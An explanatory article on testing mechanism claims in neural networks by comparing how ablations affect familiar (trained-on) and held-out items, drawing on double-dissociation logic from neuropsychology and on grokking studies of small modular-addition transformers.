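# Testing claims about neural network mechanisms by their effects on familiar and held-out items

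## What is a mechanism claim, and what counts as a familiar or held-out item?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. By their definition, someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

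A mechanism claim is a statement that named parts of a model perform a named computation that produces some behaviour. "These three attention heads copy a person's name to the end of the sentence" is an example, but "The model knows grammar" is not, because it names neither parts nor a computation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to point to particular parts, show how they fit together, be testable by intervention, and be "predictive on new examples". The last requirement is ambiguous, because an example can be new to the model or new to the person studying the model.

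### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

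h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. "Attn" stands for the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for each token in view, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current position. "MLP" is the multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (often one that turns negatives into zero), and projects the result back down. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest score is the most likely. A part's activation is the value it takes on a particular input.

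The "named parts" in a mechanism claim can be large or small. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models of up to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts when they counted attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted single MLP neurons instead.

### Circuits and ablations

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. In indirect object identification, a much-studied behaviour, a language model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the station. Tom gave a ticket to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in the small model GPT-2 to a circuit of attention heads. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually define the behaviour by a dataset of prompts and judge the circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the full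 model's performance on that dataset it reproduces. The dataset is therefore part of the claim that the circuit produces the behaviour.

Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means disabling it, usually by overwriting its activation while the model runs. The common methods differ in what they replace the activation with.

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros.
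- Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activation over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the activation the same part had on a different input.

The choice between zeroing an activation and replacing it with one from another prompt affects what the experiment removes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". As a model processes this prompt, its activations encode that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation removes whatever part of this information it held. Copying in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, add that zeroing typically puts a network into a state it was never in during training,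 whereas a resampled activation is at least one the network actually produces.

### A lookup table and a rule

Two different mechanisms can give identical answers on everything a network was trained on. The standard illustration is modular addition, in which you add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed modulus and keep the remainder, as when adding hours on a clock. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the modulus 113, so that 110 + 5 = 115 gives 2. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check them all. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

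A network could get the training pairs right by storing an answer for each, as a lookup table does, or by applying a rule that computes the remainder for any pair. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes an explicit lookup table that holds the correct answer for 3,830 training pairs and gives every possible answer a score of zero on the other 8,939. Choosing among those tied scores amounts to random guessing, which is right once in 113 tries, or about 0.885% of the time, while the rule is right on all 12,769 pairs.

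The table and the rule give the same answers to the training pairs, so any score that depends only on those answers must be the same for both. Each of the 8,939 other pairs could receive any of 113 answers, so 113 to the power 8,939 different functions, including the rule, fit the training pairs perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour within single training runs. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Someone watching only training accuracy would have missed the jump, even though the network's computation had changed to one based on rotations around a circle.

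Accuracy on new pairs is much more informative, but it does not identify the mechanism either. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit at the same time. In their simplified model, the network's logits are a weighted sum of the two circuits' logits. They predicted that a training set of intermediate size would leave the circuits about equally strong, and they produced a network that got 83% of new pairs right. They also expect a fully grokked network to keep a weak memorising circuit beside a strong generalising one. Even if a network gets every new pair right, its answers to training pairs may therefore still come partly from memorisation. Determining which parts of the network produce its answers requires intervening inside it.

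### Two meanings of "held out"

A familiar item is an input that appeared with its answer in the model's training data. A held-out item is an input of the same kind that was not in the training data. This is the usual meaning of "held-out" in machine learning. For example, in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), another analysis of modular addition, the held-out set is every pair outside the training set.

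Interpretability research often uses "held-out" for examples that are new to the researchers' procedure, even if the model has seen them before. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and measured the effects of ablation on 200 others, which they call held-out. They call the 1,000 examples a training set, though no model was trained on them for the study. The split doesn't show whether the models had already seen the 200 examples. One task was adding two-digit numbers, as in 47 + 63. Only 8,100 such sums exist, so the enormous training text of a modern language model probably contains most of them.

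We can use "discovery set" to mean the inputs a researcher used to find a mechanism, whether or not the model was trained on them. An item can be in the training data, the discovery set, both, or neither. Suppose a network has trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and a researcher locates its mechanism using 200 of the training pairs and 200 of the others. Then 200 pairs are in both sets, 200 are only in the discovery set, and the rest are either only in the training data or in neither.

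| | In the discovery set | Outside the discovery set |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (in the training data) | 110 + 5 = 2. The network trained on this pair, and the researcher used it to find the mechanism. | 40 + 90 = 17. The network trained on this pair, but the researcher did not use it. |
| Held-out (not in the training data) | 7 + 109 = 3. The network never trained on this pair, but the researcher used it to find the mechanism. | 62 + 75 = 24. The network never trained on this pair, and the researcher did not use it. |

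The columns separate pairs the researcher used to find the mechanism from pairs the researcher did not use. If a circuit accounts for the network's behaviour in the left column but not the right, the researcher has probably picked out parts that happened to matter for a few hundred examples. The rows separate pairs the network could have stored from pairs it could not. The common mistake is to change both row and column at once, by finding a mechanism on familiar pairs and then testing it on held-out pairs that the researcher has not used. If the claim fails there, the researcher may have overfitted the discovery set, or the network may treat familiar and held-out pairs differently, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

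Researchers can easily sort items into the columns because they choose their own examples. Sorting items into the rows is harder because it requires knowing what was in the training data. Researchers can keep a list of the training items for modular addition, but they may have to guess for a language model trained on a vast and often unpublished collection of text.

Absence from the list is also not quite enough to make an item held-out. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a network for addition modulo 67 that begins by looking up a vector for each number in the same table and adding the two vectors. Because the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum of the vectors, the network must give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer whatever it has learned. Withholding 5 + 3 while training on 3 + 5 would therefore not test whether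 the network had learned anything more than a lookup table.

### Distribution shift

In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the pairs left out of training are the same kind of input as the training pairs. Distribution shift, by contrast, is a change in the kind of input, such as longer sentences or a new template.

*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) analyses a network that has to add many numbers at once. In a training scheme devised by Saxena and colleagues, each training input has random values in a random number of slots and zeros in the rest, while test inputs have random values in every slot. With twenty slots and a modulus of 113, the scheme's formulas imply that about 11% of training inputs contain no zeros, against 84% of test inputs. Poor performance after a shift like this does not by itself show that the network memorised its training data,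 because it might equally have learned a real method that works for sums with few nonzero terms and fails on longer ones.

With language models, the shift that matters is often a departure from the discovery set. Swapping two other names into the sentence about Anna and Tom gives a new example of the same kind, but adding a third person and a long subordinate clause gives a shift, even though the model's training text surely contained plenty of sentences like that. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that experiments which swap activations between prompts support no conclusions beyond the distribution of prompts used. *From Approximation to Emergence* puts the same limit on mechanistic explanations in general, which hold for a stated behaviour and a stated distribution of examples. A circuit found on the short template may therefore fail on the long sentence because the researcher described it too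 narrowly, regardless of whether the model memorised anything.

### From a drop in performance to a mechanism

A drop in performance after a researcher disables the named parts is weak evidence for a mechanism claim on its own, because damage to a network tends to hurt many things at once. Using a method that estimates each part's importance from gradients, Li and Subramani found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for each of six tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating a circuit found for another task. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. These coarse circuits did matter to most of the tasks, but they mattered about as much to other tasks as to their own. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

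The absence of a drop in performance can also mislead, by making an important component look less important than it is. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often partly compensated.

A selective change in performance looks like better evidence. If disabling the parts said to carry out a rule ruins the answers to held-out items but leaves familiar ones largely intact, general damage is no longer the obvious explanation. The same is true if disabling the parts said to store answers has the reverse effect. But something in the network other than the claimed mechanism might still produce such a selective change.

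## What does the familiar versus held-out test predict?

A selective drop in performance supports a mechanism claim only if the claim implies, before the experiment, which items should suffer. The test therefore needs a measure of selectivity. Let d_F be the drop in accuracy on familiar items when a researcher ablates the named parts, and let d_H be the drop on held-out items. The differential effect is the difference between the two:

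differential effect = d_H − d_F

It is positive when the ablation hurts held-out items more, and negative when it hurts familiar items more.

In an invented example, a network answers 98% of familiar items and 90% of held-out items correctly, and a researcher claims that twelve of its neurons carry out the rule. Ablating those neurons lowers accuracy to 95% on familiar items and 12% on held-out items. The drops are 3 points (d_F) and 78 points (d_H), so the differential effect is 75 points. The researcher then ablates twelve random neurons from the same layer, and accuracy falls to 96% on familiar items and 88% on held-out items. Both drops are 2 points, so the differential effect is zero. General damage is therefore a poor explanation of the 75 points, since ablating random neurons does not have the same selective effect.

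### What each claim predicts

| Claim about the ablated parts | d_F | d_H | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry out a rule, and the network has a separate memory for its training items | Small | Large | Large and positive |
| They store answers to training items and do nothing else | Large | Near zero | Large and negative |
| They carry out a rule that serves both kinds of item | Large | Large | Near zero |
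| They are irrelevant to the behaviour | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The hypothetical result fits a network that has both a rule and a separate memory. Once the rule is gone, the network can still get familiar answers from the memory, but the memory contains no answers for items the network never saw.

A differential effect near zero is harder to interpret. Suppose that ablating the twelve neurons had lowered accuracy to 20% on familiar items and 12% on held-out items. Both drops would be 78 points, so the differential effect would be zero, as it was for the random neurons, but the network would still depend heavily on these twelve. It might compute every answer by the rule, including the answers it saw in training, or its stored answers might depend on the parts that carry out the rule, as they do in some networks. The claim that the parts carry out the rule can therefore be true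 even when the differential effect is near zero. Such a result is evidence only against the further claim that the network can answer familiar items without those parts. If a researcher reports only the difference, without d_F and d_H, readers can't tell whether the parts matter at all.

The prediction that ablating a memory store ruins performance on familiar items also holds only if nothing else in the network can answer them. In modular addition, every correct training answer is also the answer the rule gives, so a network with an intact rule could lose its whole memory store and still score 100% on the training pairs. Psychologists who study reading dealt with the same problem decades ago by carefully choosing which words to test.

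### Invented words and two routes for reading

Researchers used new items to distinguish knowing a rule from remembering an example long before anyone ablated a language model. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko (1958) showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them it was a "wug". She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". She reasoned that a child who knows the plural "witches" may have memorised it, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of "gutch" must have some rule for making plurals.

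The children gave the right plural 91% of the time for both the invented word "wug" and the real word "glass". But when Berko gave them "tass", a new word patterned after "glass", only 36% said "tasses". Most of the others confidently said "two tass". They knew "glasses" and could add a simple *s* or *z* sound to a new word, but most could not extend the ending in "glasses" to a new word. Past tenses showed a similar gap, with 73% correct on "melted" and 33% on the invented "motted". An average over all the invented words would have hidden that the children's rule covered only some kinds of new word, and an average over a neural network's held-out set can hide the same thing.

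Berko also saw that success on a new word can overstate what a child knows. English does not allow an *s* sound straight after a *g* in the same consonant cluster, so a child who knows only to add some hissing sound can still say "wugs" correctly, with a *z* sound. After "kra", "tor" and "lun", either sound is possible in English, so the child has to choose. Between 79% and 86% of the children got these right, which is better evidence for a plural rule than "wugs" is.

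Berko's test can show that a speaker has a rule, but not where the rule is or whether the speaker also has a separate memory. To investigate those questions, psychologists turned to people with brain damage. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, sets out the two-route account of reading aloud. One route retrieves the stored pronunciation of a whole word, and the other assembles a pronunciation from rules that link letters to sounds. Only the stored route can get "pint" right, because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". The invented word "slint" has no stored pronunciation, so a reader has to use the rules. Both routes give the right answer for "mint".

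Damage to each route should therefore produce a different disorder, and both disorders exist. People with surface dyslexia can read invented words but tend to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. People with phonological dyslexia can read real words but struggle with invented ones. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes an extreme case of each. Patient KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.

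The correct training pairs in modular addition are all like "mint". They can help reveal a rule, because ablating the rule should make the network fail on held-out pairs but not on training pairs it has also memorized. They are less useful for revealing a memory, because the network can still use the rule to answer them after the memory is ablated. To find a memory store, a researcher needs some items like "pint", whose training answers differ from the ones the rule gives.

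### Why a double dissociation is stronger than a single one

A single dissociation occurs when a lesion impairs one task and spares another. Both tasks may still depend on the same mechanism, with the impaired task demanding more of it. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, illustrate this with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because running demands more of the same knee. Likewise, held-out items may be harder than familiar ones, so a moderate ablation of a single mechanism that serves both could impair performance on held-out items first.

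In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy he called double dissociation. One patient fails at task A and succeeds at task B, while another patient, with damage elsewhere, fails at B and succeeds at A. If B were simply the easier task, we would not expect to find the second patient. Davies gives an example of how much the second patient can matter. A patient known as HM could hold a string of digits in mind briefly but could not form new long-term memories. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, so information was evidently reaching KF's long-term memory by some other path.

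To show a double dissociation in the invented network, the researcher must also find parts that store answers. Suppose ablating them lowers accuracy from 98% to 40% on familiar items and from 90% to 85% on held-out items. The differential effect is 5 − 58 = −53 points, compared with +75 for the rule neurons.

Opposite signs are not quite enough, however, because two amounts of damage to one system can produce them, as Davies explains Shallice showed. For example, a single mechanism might serve both kinds of item, with the same starting accuracies of 98% on familiar items and 90% on held-out ones. As the researcher removes more of its parts, held-out accuracy might fall steadily, while familiar accuracy stays high at first and then drops sharply. Removing 30% of the parts might leave 95% on familiar items and 60% on held-out ones, for a differential effect of +27. Removing 60% might leave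 10% and 30%, for a differential effect of −28. But the larger ablation would do more harm to both kinds of item, as one would expect from more of the same damage.

Shallice proposed comparing the two patients on each task, as well as the two tasks within each patient. For ablations, this means that removing the rule parts must lower performance on held-out items more than removing the memory parts does, and the reverse must be true for familiar items. The invented network passes this test. Its performance on held-out items drops by 78 points without the rule parts and 5 without the memory parts, and its performance on familiar items drops by 3 and 58 points, respectively.

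Ablation has some advantages over the study of patients. Neuropsychologists usually have to compare two people, so they assume that both had the same mental architecture before their injuries. An interpretability researcher can damage the same network twice and knows exactly where the damage is. Neuropsychologists also assume that the undamaged parts work roughly as before. This assumption is only partly safe for networks. Ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, but later layers can compensate for the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found.

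### Objections to double dissociation

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two processes, because a single process can produce the same pattern, for instance if strengthening it helps one task and harms the other. Davies mentions a similar case, in which Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation in a network by setting one parameter, which controls how strongly the units respond to their inputs, either low or high. Dunn and Kirsner also object to the assumption that a lesion or an experimental variable affects only one process, which they think few psychologists would still accept.

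They suggest looking instead for a reversed association, a relationship between performance on two tasks that changes direction. The invented network has one. When its three conditions are ordered by familiar accuracy (40%, 95% and 98%), their held-out accuracies are 85%, 12% and 90%, which fall and then rise. A single process cannot produce this pattern if strengthening it always moves a given score in the same direction. The argument depends on the small gaps between 95% and 98% and between 85% and 90%, so the researcher needs enough items to be sure that at least one of these gaps is real.

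*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a more troubling case for interpretability, in a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words, such as "bed", much better than abstract ones, such as "fact", and at least one patient showed the reverse. Damage to Plaut's network could produce a difference in either direction, although all its connections took part in reading both kinds of word. It had no separate systems for the two kinds, which would be the obvious explanation for the patients' results. Removing 20% of the connections that led from spelling towards meaning severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in a loop that cleaned up the meaning did more harm to concrete words.

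Davies explains that the connections from spelling produced a first approximation of a word's meaning, which the loop then refined. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tended to occur together, so the loop became better at filling in missing ones. The network could therefore recover a concrete word's meaning from a poor first approximation, but damage to the loop affected concrete words more. Abstract words depended more on an accurate first approximation.

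Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", because the two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and damage revealed the difference. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the usual inference. Someone who saw only the double dissociation might have called one set the abstract-word reader and the other the concrete-word reader, and both names would have been wrong. Similarly, a double dissociation between familiar and held-out items would show that two groups of parts contribute unequally to them, but the researcher would have to examine what the parts compute to establish that one group holds a rule and the other a list of answers.

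Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined individual hidden units (the units between input and output) in 20 small networks. They trained each network to copy a pattern of eight bits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. They then ablated each network's 16 hidden units one at a time. On average, about five of these ablations left a network better at the ordinary patterns than at the exceptions, and about four did the opposite. In the network they describe in detail, the units whose loss mainly hurt the exceptions encoded the exceptional patterns, and most of those whose loss hurt ordinary copying encoded single input bits.

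In a second task, which involved judging logical arguments, the match was looser. Ablating one unit caused errors only on arguments of the form "if ... then", but the unit also responded to arguments of the form "not both". A researcher who looked only at the errors would have described the unit's role too narrowly. If ablating a part doesn't lower performance on one kind of item, the part may still be involved in processing those items.

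Two abilities in a large language model can look separate or not depending on whether researchers compare the parts of their circuits or what the circuits can do. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits in five models for five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as grammar, and five that depend on abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Circuits for the two groups shared few parts, but so did circuits for different form-based tasks. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, a division did appear, because circuits for form-based tasks did better on other form-based tasks than on the rest.

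Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment using a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They made 100 copies from ten trained networks and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. At every level of damage, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words. By the traditional logic, one copy of each kind is enough for a double dissociation, even though all the damage was to the same set of connections. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in their single-route network were just the two tails of a bell curve.

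Interpretability researchers can answer this objection in a way that is rarely possible with patients. They can ablate many random groups of parts, plot how much the effect of each ablation differs between familiar and held-out items, and check whether the difference for the claimed parts lies far outside that range. Choosing the two most extreme results after seeing them all proves very little.

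Bullinaria found that network size also matters. Small networks often produce convincing double dissociations because single units have a large influence on the output. As he added hidden units, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. This advantage depended on training frequency. When he trained the network on irregular items 20 times as often, they became more robust than the rarer regular items. An apparent difference between a rule and a memory may therefore reflect how often the network trained on each kind of item.

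Davies accepts that separate modules are never the only possible explanation of a double dissociation, but he argues that critics who make this point are attacking a claim that careful neuropsychologists did not make. In his view, science in general works by choosing the best available explanation, and a double dissociation can still favour one theory over another. Nick Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general principle, but he notes that even the single dissociation in phonological dyslexia challenges some network models of reading. On either view, how strongly a dissociation supports a theory depends on which rival explanations remain.

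A specific prediction made in advance can rule out some of those rivals. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and compared its errors with those of 88 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. Because the model has no stage for assembling speech sounds, they predicted that four kinds of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning, would fall on the same pictures for model and patients, and that two kinds of sound-related error would not. They made no prediction about two other kinds. The four kinds predicted to match did so, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50, and the two without a prediction also matched. The two sound-related kinds showed no significant correlation. A general tendency for some pictures to be harder than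 others would not easily explain this difference.

### A network that repeats words

*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to Berko's test combined with brain damage. Psychologists have proposed two routes for repeating words, as they have for reading them. One route uses a store of familiar words, and the other applies rules to new ones. Dager and colleagues asked whether a network would develop both routes without anyone building them in. They trained a recurrent network on the 30,000 most frequent English words. The network takes in a word one speech sound at a time, updates a list of internal numbers at each step, and then produces the sounds in order.

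The intact network correctly repeated every real word in the test and 97.25% of the invented ones, such as "quab" and "curroxima". To ensure that the invented words were new, the researchers used only those that differed from every real word by at least a quarter of their length. They then made 128 damaged networks, each with one unit's output set to zero, and tested each on 800 real and 400 invented words. If the network had two routes, some of these ablations should have mainly impaired its repetition of real words, and others its repetition of invented ones.

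None of the ablations mainly hurt real words. Most of the damaged networks got fewer than 20% of the words wrong, and all had broadly similar error rates on real and invented words, with slightly more errors on invented ones. Dager and colleagues conclude that this is at most a single dissociation. It may be less than that, because they compared error rates after ablation instead of how much accuracy dropped. The intact network already got 2.75% of invented words wrong and no real ones, so ablating an irrelevant unit would also leave slightly more errors on invented words. Some of the remaining imbalance could arise because the intact network's outputs were less certain for invented words, so any damage would more easily make them wrong.

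Ablating unit 49 did the most damage, causing errors on up to 80% of both real and invented words. The damaged network tended to stop too early, so that "framework" lost its final *k* and "fishing" lost its last two sounds. The damage was much greater for long words than for short ones. Unit 49 clearly mattered to repetition, but its differential effect was close to zero because it helped the network reach the end of both real and invented words. Dager and colleagues trained ten more networks from different random starting weights, and in each of them the most damaging ablation made the network stop early.

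These results don't rule out a separate store for familiar words, as Dager and colleagues acknowledge. Removing one unit may do little to a store spread over dozens. The task also made a store hard to detect. Repeating a word always means producing the sounds that came in, so the training words included no exceptions like "pint" in reading aloud, and a network that had lost its store could still have repeated every real word by copying. A better test would teach the network some words with irregular responses, for which copying gives the wrong answer, and then ablate units in groups.

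## Does the test work in small networks whose algorithm is known?

Dager and colleagues could not tell whether their word-repeating network had a separate store of familiar words. There is less uncertainty about networks that do modular addition. Researchers have worked out the algorithms that several small ones use, and they know which pairs each network trained on, so they can check the result of an ablation against a mechanism they already understand.

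### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. In their most striking example, they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training items right within 1,000 weight updates. Held-out accuracy barely rose for the first 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up.

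The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task that involved composing permutations of five objects, the network needed at least about a quarter of the table, and near that limit each percentage point of data removed added 40–50% to the median time before it generalised. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes tested. On some tables, the network never generalised within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training items but did not generalise even when trained on 95% of the table.

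Grokking is convenient for testing mechanism claims because one training run produces a network that has only memorised its training items and, later, one that has learned a rule. The two networks have the same architecture, training items and training accuracy.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer for addition modulo 113 uses a rule that works like a dial with 113 marks. The network represents each number as an angle on the dial, adds the two angles and converts the result back to a number. A sum of 113 or more goes past the top of the dial and lands on the remainder after division by 113.

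The network uses several dials at once. On the dial with frequency k, the number a is at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. Consecutive numbers are neighbours when k = 1 and 14 marks apart when k = 14. The computation has three steps for each frequency.

1. The embedding table, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of the two angles: sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb).
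2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The logit for c is roughly a weighted sum of the last cosine over the frequencies the network uses. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

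With a single frequency, the correct answer would only narrowly outscore some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

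Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights and activations. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple function of one key frequency, and a sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. They wrote the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves, and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A perfect network has a loss of zero, and one that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.73.

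The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised it considerably. Deleting any one of the other 51 did no harm, and this comparison serves the same purpose as a control with random neurons. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the key sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each had three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

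### Following the rule and the memory through training

These ablations establish that the finished network needs the key frequencies. To find out how much it had relied on memory earlier, Nanda and colleagues applied two measures to the network throughout training:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except those of the key frequencies. It is low if the rule can produce the right answers alone.
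- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those pairs without the rule.

The researchers expected a memorised table to be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that deleting five of them would barely affect it. They therefore predicted that excluded loss would stay low while the network answered training pairs from memory and rise once it answered them by the rule, and they observed this pattern.

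| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls along with training loss | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The middle phase is the most informative because the network steadily replaced its memorised answers to the training pairs with computed ones, while the training loss and the held-out loss hardly moved for 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Held-out accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the remaining memorisation, which had been interfering with the rule's answers to new pairs. The other four networks also finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but their later phases came at different times.

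The researchers chose the key frequencies by examining the finished network, so it is not very surprising that deleting them does damage at the end of training. But the prediction could still have failed, because this choice did not guarantee that deleting them would do no damage at epoch 1,400, or that the damage would grow while the ordinary losses stayed flat.

That prediction is about training time, however. Excluded loss tracks only the training pairs across checkpoints, whereas the differential effect compares familiar and held-out items at a single checkpoint. In this network, the differential effect would have been a poor guide. At epoch 1,400, deleting the key frequencies would hurt neither kind of item, since the network does not yet use the rule and gets most held-out pairs wrong anyway. At epoch 14,000, it would destroy accuracy on both. In between, it could lower accuracy on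 the training pairs while leaving the already very low held-out accuracy unchanged. The differential effect would then be negative, as expected from parts that store answers, even though the deleted waves carry the rule. Using accuracy for this comparison therefore requires a network that can already answer the held-out items.

### Networks that must memorise wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, came much closer to running the full test. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs. In the main experiment, they replaced 35% of the training answers, or roughly 1,650, with random numbers, which made those pairs the equivalent of irregular words.

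Without weight decay or other regularization, the network learned to give the corrupted answers for the corrupted pairs and still got nearly all the held-out pairs right. Doshi and colleagues call this coexistence. They proposed that two groups of neurons were responsible, and that they could distinguish the groups by their weights alone.

The rule depends on waves, so a neuron that takes part in it should have weights that rise and fall regularly as one goes through the numbers from 0 to 96. To measure this, Doshi and colleagues borrowed the inverse participation ratio from physics. For a list of weights u, they first compute its Fourier components ũ₁, ũ₂, ..., which give the strength of each wave in the list. The ratio is then

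IPR(u) = (|ũ₁|⁴ + |ũ₂|⁴ + ...) / (|ũ₁|² + |ũ₂|² + ...)²

The ratio is 1 if a single component carries everything, 1/2 if two components share it equally, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 do. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the output, and its score is the average of their three ratios. In the coexistence network, the scores fell into a high group and a low group.

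Doshi and colleagues then pruned (permanently removed) the neurons one at a time in order of score, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest.

| Neurons pruned first | Held-out pairs | Training pairs with correct answers | Training pairs with corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| Highest ratio | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high for longer |

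For the corrupted pairs, "accuracy" means giving the corrupted answer. As the researchers removed the low-ratio neurons, overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training pairs with correct answers. This is a fairly strong double dissociation because the researchers chose the neurons by a property of their weights, not by whether removing them gave the desired pattern.

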